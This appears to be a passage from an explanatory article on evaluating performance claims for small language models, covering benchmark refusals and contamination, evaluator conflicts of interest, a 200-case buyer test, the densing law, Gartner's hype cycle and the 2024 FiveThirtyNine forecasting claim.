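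Evaluators handled Opus 4.8's answers in different ways. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 had answered about 8% of its tasks and published a blended score. Vals AI published one set of scores that included Opus 4.8's answers and another that counted refusals as failures. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall score only from 75.14 to 74.92, but it lowered the GPQA-Diamond score from 93.18 (2nd place) to 55.56 (94th).

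Both GPQA figures are correct. The lower one shows a biologist how often Fable 5 itself will answer correctly, and the higher one shows how well Anthropic's whole service does with the fallback switched on. Neither measures what the model could do without the screening. To get closer to that, Agents' Last Exam separated out the tasks that Fable 5 had completed without the fallback. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of those, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5, but this comparison leaves out the subjects that Anthropic's screening blocked.

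ARC Prize didn't run its verified tests because Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days, and the foundation would not expose its hidden puzzles on those terms.

When a company offers a small model only over the internet, evaluators can't see whether the company has changed the model, added a filter or passed a hard question to a larger model. A downloaded model stays the same, so two evaluators can be sure they tested the same one.

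### Conflicts of interest, access and delay

Some evaluators have business with the companies they rank. *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests* reported that Scale AI, which helps companies prepare training data, launched leaderboards based on its own private tests. It might therefore be grading its customers, and the data it sells could resemble its test questions. Artificial Analysis bases 15% of its decision index on its own version of a test that TypeSafe designed, and it has worked with Google DeepMind to launch one of DeepMind's benchmarks. These arrangements don't prove bias. Jev, for example, isn't among the three leaders on the decision index. But readers should know about them, and also that the auditors of BDH-CQ were its co-authors.

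Some developers can get their models independently tested more easily than others. Scale's leaderboards began with 11 models from five large developers, and anyone else had to contact the company. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 before its launch, which an unknown start-up can't count on. Open leaderboards are easier to enter, and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard drew two million visitors in a year, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*, although it relied on open benchmarks. Small models are cheap to run, so money is often a smaller obstacle for them, but evaluators' time is scarce and tends to go to models that people are already talking about.

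Checks also arrive late. Benchmark Heaven scored Jev five days after its launch, which was unusually fast, but developers had already created thousands of projects with it. ARC Prize took about two months to publish its analysis of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, and Answer.AI's trial of Devin appeared the year after the launch. By then the product may have changed. Benchmark Heaven tested Jev 1.13, and TypeSafe introduced version 1.14 the following month.

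### How to judge a claim in an hour

A reader who doesn't want to wait can learn a lot from the announcement and a few searches:

1. Spend five minutes writing the claim out in full, with the exact model, the rival, the test, both scores and who ran each. If the announcement doesn't give enough information to do this, there isn't yet a claim to check.
2. Spend 15 minutes counting. Note how many questions and runs there were, and how many tests the model won, lost and tied. Then see whether its average lead survives without its biggest win.
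3. Spend 15 minutes reading the test's questions and ask how many resemble the work the model would do.
4. Spend ten minutes looking for missing comparisons, especially the model it started from, a current rival and a simple rule.
5. Spend the last 15 minutes looking for a check by someone unconnected with the developer. Make sure it covers the same version, and find out whether the questions were new or hidden.

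The third step can overturn an otherwise convincing result. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks, GPT-5.5 did better than Claude Opus 4.8 on 57, worse on 22 and equally well on 34. Chance is very unlikely to produce such an uneven split. But in *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, a programmer found only one task that even vaguely resembled their work from the past year, and concluded that the score was "meaningless to me personally".

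An hour isn't long enough to rule out contamination or a lucky run. A claim that does well on the first four steps but has no outside check is worth testing before anyone relies on it.

### How to test a model on 200 labelled cases

Saha tested six decision models on 100 logs from an apartment-leasing agent, looking for logs that contained an error. The target was at least 80% on both precision, the share of flagged logs that really contained one, and recall, the share of errors caught. Three models could reach it, and Jev was not among them. A buyer can do something similar with 200 cases:

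1. Take recent cases from the company's own records and have people label them before anyone sees the model's answers. Two people should label some of the same cases, because if they often disagree, no model can score well.
2. Write down the lowest acceptable precision and recall, and the highest acceptable cost.
3. Use 50 cases to improve the wording of the question. Don't look at the model's answers to the other 150 until the wording is final.
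4. Run the candidate on those 150, along with the company's current method, a simple rule and a cheap language model. TypeSafe publishes an adapter for comparing Jev with language models.
5. Divide the 150 into five groups of 30. Choose the cutoff that works best on four groups, measure the results on the fifth, and repeat until every group has been the fifth. If no cutoff meets the minimums, reject the model and leave the minimums alone.
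6. Compare the candidate with the current method case by case. Count the cases that only the candidate got right and those that only the current method got right. The difference should be at least twice the square root of their total.
7. Reverse the order of the options, ask again, and count how many answers change.

In the sixth step, suppose only the candidate is right on 17 cases and only the current method is right on 7. The difference is 10, which is slightly more than twice the square root of the 24 cases combined (9.8), so the candidate narrowly passes. If the split were 15 to 9, the difference would be 6 and the candidate would not pass.

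Each model needs its own cutoff. hev mind's *OpenAI makes four* (2026) describes using decision models to sort search results, discarding any result with a probability below 0.1. That cutoff had worked for Jev, but with OpenAI's model it discarded a quarter of the relevant results in one set of scientific documents. OpenAI was still offering the model as a test version and might change it, so a buyer should keep the 200 cases and rerun them after every update.

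Recall is harder to measure when positive cases are rare. If only a tenth of the cases are positive, the 150 will contain about 15 positives, and a model that catches 12 of them could plausibly have a true recall anywhere from 55% to 93%. The buyer can instead collect 100 positive and 100 negative cases, but then has to correct the precision for how rare positives are in ordinary use. A model that catches 80% of the positives and wrongly flags 10% of the negatives has a precision of 89% on that balanced sample. In 1,000 ordinary cases, it would flag 80 of the 100 positives and 90 of the 900 negatives, so its precision would be about 47%.

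## When do claims for small models hold up, and does hype predict failure?

The small model will sometimes win a test like that. A general model uses most of its parameters for abilities that any one job doesn't need, and these can be of little help in a specialized task such as chess. *When Smaller Models Win* (Rosenblat, 2026, republished by O'Reilly) points out that ChatGPT and some of its competitors would start breaking the rules a few moves into a game. Stockfish, a chess program that runs on an ordinary computer, is much stronger than any human.

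Stockfish searches through possible moves, so it is better evidence for specialized software than for small language models. Rosenblat also trained a small language model, with 15 million parameters, on a Mac mini. It correctly predicted a human player's next move 27% of the time. The model had clearly learned something, since a typical position has around 30 legal moves and guessing at random would be right about 3% of the time. But Rosenblat mentions the experiment only in a footnote and gives no baseline, such as always choosing the most common move at that stage of the game. Predicting what a person will play is also a different skill from playing well.

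Rosenblat's other examples are closer to commercial work. LiteResearcher, a 4-billion-parameter model, beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some search benchmarks. Another model of the same size outperformed the GPT-5 series in a few kinds of negotiation, such as salary talks. Both results come from selected tests, which Rosenblat did not rerun.

The essay is more convincing about control. A company that runs its own model can block illegal moves, read the probability of every token, and add rules for its own task. It can also fine-tune the model cheaply with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original network unchanged.

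### A small model that directs a large one

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (August 2026), the London start-up Inherent makes the bolder claim that Faraday, an agent built on a 27-billion-parameter model, beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at reproducing published research. Each of the 310 tasks gives the agent limited time and computing power to recreate a figure from a paper without seeing the original. The tasks come from 100 papers on machine learning and its uses in science.

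Inherent did several things well. It ran both rivals in their makers' own programming harnesses with reasoning effort set to extra high, so it did not obviously handicap them. It kept some scientific fields out of the training tasks and tested Faraday on those too. It also reported results for Qwen3.6-27B, the model it built Faraday from, so readers can see how much the training added.

But Inherent also designed the tasks, trained Faraday on some of them, and ran the comparison. An AI judge grades the attempts. Inherent checked the judge's grades against experts' rankings, but Faraday had been trained on rewards from that kind of judge and its rivals had not.

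IT之家's *小模型赢了GPT-5.5！这家初创公司有点东西* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch interview, also complicates the claim about size by reporting that Faraday uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Codex to write its code. The 27-billion-parameter model decides which experiments to run, and GPT-5.5, one of the large systems it is said to beat, does the programming. If the result holds up, a small model trained for the job directs GPT-5.5 better than GPT-5.5 directs itself. That would be useful to know, but a customer would still have to pay for GPT-5.5.

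To separate the two contributions, Inherent could keep the coding tool and put Claude, GPT-5.5 or the untrained Qwen model in Faraday's place.

### From the frontier to a home graphics card

Small models also improve quickly. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a single top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run a model as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the real delay may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks.

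Epoch AI's data, which run to August 2025, show how much the choice of test can matter. For each of two small models, the table shows how much earlier the first leading model with an equal or higher score was released.

| Test | Delay for Qwen3 30B (July 2025) | Delay for Phi-4, 15B (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | 8 months | 3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, broad knowledge | 8 months | 7 months |
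| Artificial Analysis index | 6 months | 7 months |
| Chatbot Arena, visitors' votes | 8 months | At least 18 months |

Qwen3 trails the frontier by a similar amount of time on all four measures. Phi-4 was only three months behind on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, but visitors to Chatbot Arena liked its answers less than those of GPT-4 from June 2023. Votes partly reflect style, so this doesn't prove that Microsoft tuned Phi-4 to the science test. But an announcement based on GPQA-Diamond alone would have made the model look much closer to the frontier than it seemed to users.

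By this estimate, a 30-billion-parameter model that matches the best large model of a year ago is doing about as well as its predecessors did. One that matches the best model available at its release would be surprising, so the announcement should come with much stronger evidence.

Newer figures cover open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but these models can be enormous. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them with closed models using an Artificial Analysis index that puts models from different years on one scale. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

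These numbers have little bearing on home computers. Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, has 2.5 trillion parameters, around 90 times as many as Faraday's. Raschka also counts only public releases and notes that the labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

Other measurements broadly agree, except on private tests. Epoch AI puts the average delay for open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks and finds a delay of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Public tests may make open models look about four months more advanced than they are. Contamination and tuning would both produce this gap, but the private tests may also cover harder or different work.

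### The densing law

The best-known attempt to describe this progress with a formula is the "densing law". Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as:

density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score / parameters the model has

A model's density is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its test scores, divided by the number the model actually has. A 4-billion-parameter model with a density of 3 does as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model would. To find the size of the matching reference model, the researchers trained a series of small reference models and fitted curves linking size to test scores.

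They then plotted the highest density reached by each date. Its natural logarithm rose by about 0.0073 a day, so density doubled about every 95 days (ln 2 / 0.0073). The preprint covered 29 models. The version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* covers 51 and gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months between February 2023 and April 2025, according to Tsinghua University in *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

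At that rate, density grows elevenfold in a year, and a 30-billion-parameter model would match today's trillion-parameter models in about 18 months. In a talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman similarly expects a single gaming card to run a model as capable as GLM 5.2, a large open model, by late 2027, when the forecast can be checked.

The trend is real, but the exact rate is uncertain. The trend follows the best model at each date, so it partly reflects the luck and tuning that put those models at the top. The researchers took scores from developers' own reports where they could and used five public benchmarks, including MATH, whose questions leaked into Qwen2.5's training data. They acknowledge that contamination and over-tuning can inflate density, which is partly why they left out models with later instruction training. Some of them work at ModelBest, which makes small models,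 and one of its MiniCPM models is among the densest in the paper.

Developers often make small models by cutting down or distilling a larger one, but this doesn't guarantee that the small model is efficient. When Xiao and colleagues tested models made this way, all but one had a lower density than the original. They suspect that the small models didn't get enough training afterwards.

### Facts take up space

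The densing law mixes skills with knowledge, which seem to behave differently. A model can learn one procedure for long division and use it on any numbers, but it has to store the year a particular museum opened because it can't work it out. If the year could be anywhere from 1500 to 2025, recording it takes about 9 bits. Earlier research suggests that language models store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so storing the year takes the capacity of two to five parameters, regardless of how the model is trained.

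*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested this idea with 1,400 factual questions, from famous facts to the research fields of obscure computer scientists. If the densing law applied to such facts, scores for models of a given size should have risen by about 1.3 points a month. Across 100 open-weight models, they rose by about 0.1 points a month, indistinguishable from zero. Total parameter count also predicted scores better than active parameter count, so a mixture-of-experts model can store more facts than its active parameter count suggests.

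The paper became better known for its estimates of the size of closed models, which did not hold up well. Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's code and found that about 10% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that the code scored models differently from the way the paper described. Correcting these problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence consider neither number reliable.

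The finding about facts held in every variation Benjamin and Lawrence tried. They object only to Li's statement that it "falsifies" the densing law, which was not meant to cover recall of rare facts. Over the same period, models of a given size have become much better at programming and general tests. Together, these results fit Namazu Small's weak recall of facts and support part of the VibeThinker developers' theory that reasoning needs fewer parameters than knowledge.

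### Which tasks suit a small model

A small model is most likely to succeed on a narrow task with plenty of training data and answers that a program can check. Checkable answers let the developer generate practice problems and reward correct solutions, and they let the user reject wrong answers and ask again. Examples include VibeThinker's success at contest programming and the Tiny Recursive Model's at visual puzzles.

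Sorting, extraction and routing are also good candidates, even though people have to supply the labels. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will be used more for repetitive automation, and that their success will draw investment into efficient models for particular fields. A company that makes the same decision a million times a month can afford to train a model for it, and a small saving on each decision adds up.

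Small models are a poor choice for questions that require broad knowledge from memory. Search can fill some of the gaps, but only if the model has enough stored knowledge to detect when a search is needed and evaluate the results.

Small models also tend to struggle with long, varied jobs, because small differences in reliability compound over many steps. Suppose a large model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and a small one 99%. On 200 separate questions, they would average about 199.8 and 198 right answers, which are nearly the same score. On a job with 100 steps, where any mistake ruins the result, the large model would succeed about 90% of the time and the small one about 37%. Noticing and undoing mistakes would help both models, but the small one may be worse at that too.

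Evidence on long tasks mostly concerns open models of any size. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that open and closed models can both do tasks that take a person less than eight hours, but that closed models reach tasks of 8 to 12 hours about four months earlier. These are the task lengths at which a model succeeds half the time, a success rate far below what most employers would accept. The delay is probably longer for models small enough to run at home.

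### Gartner's hype cycle

People who doubt an AI announcement often call it "hype" and expect a crash to follow. The usual picture behind that expectation is the hype cycle, which the consulting company Gartner introduced in 1995. It plots expectations against time and divides the curve into five stages:

1. **Innovation trigger.** A breakthrough, launch or demonstration attracts attention, often before there is a product anyone can use.
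2. **Peak of inflated expectations.** Publicity spreads a few early successes, and many companies join in. People expect more than the technology can yet do.
3. **Trough of disillusionment.** Trials disappoint, the press loses interest and some suppliers close. The remaining ones have to improve their products to keep their investors.
4. **Slope of enlightenment.** Users find out where the technology helps and where it doesn't, and better versions appear.
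5. **Plateau of productivity.** The technology becomes an ordinary tool with a clear market.

Gartner's curve describes whole technologies, and a single product can fail while the technology behind it does well. Jev's rush of early projects, mixed test results and cheaper rivals resemble the pattern in the curve, but those rivals may be a sign that decision models are succeeding, even if they hurt TypeSafe.

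The curve also fits almost any outcome, whether a technology recovers from its trough or disappears. Gartner marks each technology with an estimate of how long it will take to reach the plateau, and one of the options is that it will become obsolete before then.

Researchers who tested the hype cycle found little support for it as a general law. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's Hype Cycle Approach*, criticized its theoretical basis. The curve combines expectations with the technology's maturity, and the two need not move together. They also found that technologies did not consistently move through Gartner's charts as the model predicts. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the cycle in Gartner's own records and again found inconsistencies. They thought peaks, disappointments and recoveries were worth studying, though not necessarily with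 Gartner's model.

Even if the hype cycle were well confirmed, it wouldn't show that hype predicts failure. That would require comparing technologies that attracted a lot of attention with similar ones that attracted little, since many obscure technologies also fail unnoticed. Gartner's charts mostly include technologies that attracted a lot of attention.

### The superhuman forecaster of 2024

A failed claim can be false, early, or both. It is false if the system did not do what its makers said it did at the time, and early if other systems later did. Predicting future events is a good example because the same kind of claim was tested twice, two years apart.

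In September 2024, the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, announced a forecasting program called FiveThirtyNine and described its performance as superhuman. The program used OpenAI's GPT-4o to search for news, weigh the arguments and give a probability. On 177 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast world events, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 87.0% for the combined forecast of the site's users. That lead is about one question, and each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points.

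Critics mainly objected that the answers might have leaked. The questions concerned events that had already happened, so the test worked only if neither the model nor the search results contained the answers. Danny Halawi, who had built an earlier forecasting system, pointed out that GPT-4o had information about events after the cutoff date the researchers had assumed. This included Mike Johnson becoming Speaker of the US House of Representatives in late October 2023, the subject of one of the questions. Others noted that a search engine's date filter can let through pages updated later. The lead was one question, so a very small leak would have been enough to produce it.

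Halawi then ran the program's code on 324 newer questions and measured its Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. FiveThirtyNine scored 0.195, which is 22% of the way from 0.25 to a perfect score, and the Metaculus crowd scored 0.141, which is 44% of the way.

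By 2026 the best systems had closed most of that gap. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before. In a separate comparison on questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* treats this as a statistical tie. The gap had been similarly small in the spring, but 20 points a year before that.

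These results are much better evidence than the 2024 test because the forecasters answered before the events happened, so neither the training data nor a search engine could contain the outcomes. The bot team's score may still be inflated by luck if the same questions were used to choose the ten best bots. But luck is very unlikely to explain a gap that shrinks from 20 points to almost nothing and stays there for two seasons.

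The Center for AI Safety's claim was still false, even though other programs became better forecasters. Anyone who relied on FiveThirtyNine in 2024 would have got worse forecasts than Metaculus offered for free. But a sceptic would have made a bigger mistake than the Center did by concluding from Halawi's test that AI would not match good human forecasters for decades.

The same distinction applies to Reflection 70B and Devin, where later progress doesn't make the original announcements true. Attaching a date and a named system to every claim avoids confusion. If "this program forecasts better than the crowd today" is false, it stays false even if the prediction that "programs will forecast as well as the crowd within two years" comes true.

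### Almost everyone expected too little

Hype has not reliably predicted failure in forecasts of AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) checked 18 months of forecasts and found that people with low expectations had not made the best ones. The public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events) missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders, who have the most obvious reason to exaggerate, were only slightly too optimistic.

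Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies had reached $100 billion by July, according to Todd's count. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of the year. Models reached 94% by September.

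Benchmark scores can overstate ability in all the ways a small model's scores can, but a developer can't raise revenue by picking a lucky seed. Scores and revenue moved in the same direction, so it is hard to explain Todd's result as a product of flattering tests. However, the result covers only 18 months, when progress was unusually fast. In a slower period, the same company leaders might have made the least accurate predictions.

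Todd's review also covers the whole field, and mostly its largest models, so it is of very little use in judging whether a particular start-up's 3-billion-parameter model can do what the start-up claims. Fast progress may even encourage exaggeration, since developers can expect the technology to catch up with their claims before many people check them.

### Why debunked claims give no failure rate

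Counting well-known cases would overstate how often claims for small models fail, because sound claims that pass a retest rarely get much attention. People remember Reflection 70B, for example, because outsiders checked its claims and found that they did not hold up.

Suppose developers make 1,000 claims and 200 of them are false. Outsiders mostly investigate claims that look suspicious, so they check 60 of the false ones and 20 of the sound ones. Three-quarters of the claims they check are false, although the true rate is one in five. If they write up every failure but only half of the confirmations, a reader will find 60 failures among 70 published checks, or 86%. The other 140 false claims go unchecked, so a reader would also be wrong to assume that every unchallenged claim is sound.

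The same problem prevents us from saying whether hype predicts failure. People check famous claims more often, so they find more of the failures among them, even if obscure claims are just as unreliable.

Some studies come closer to measuring how often claims hold up because they start from a defined group. McGreivy and Hakim examined papers on fluid equations, Hochlehnert and colleagues examined small reasoning models, and Epoch AI examined eight flagship models. Depending on the study, the claims ranged from mostly unreliable to mostly accurate, and none of the studies covers small models in general.

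A study that could supply the missing rate would work like this:

1. List every claim published during a fixed period that a small model matches or beats a larger one, including claims on models' download pages. Hugging Face's system for collecting scores, which records later changes, could provide much of the list.
2. Draw a random sample. With 100 claims, the 95% margin of error on the failure rate would be at most about 10 points.
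3. Before running any tests, write down what each claim says and what result would count as a failure.
4. Rerun each model on the original test and on new questions of the same kind. This would separate scores that nobody can reproduce from scores that depend on leaked questions.
5. Count claims that nobody can test as a separate group. Leaving them out would reward companies for keeping their models closed.
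6. Publish every result, including the confirmations.

To test whether hype predicts failure, the researchers would also record how much attention each claim received in its first week, before anyone had checked it. They would need about 90 heavily promoted claims and 90 obscure ones to have a good chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 50% and 30%. Writing new test questions would probably cost the most.

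The researchers should repeat the same tasks two years later with the best small models available then. If a claim failed the first time but a newer model of the same size passes, the claim was premature as well as false.
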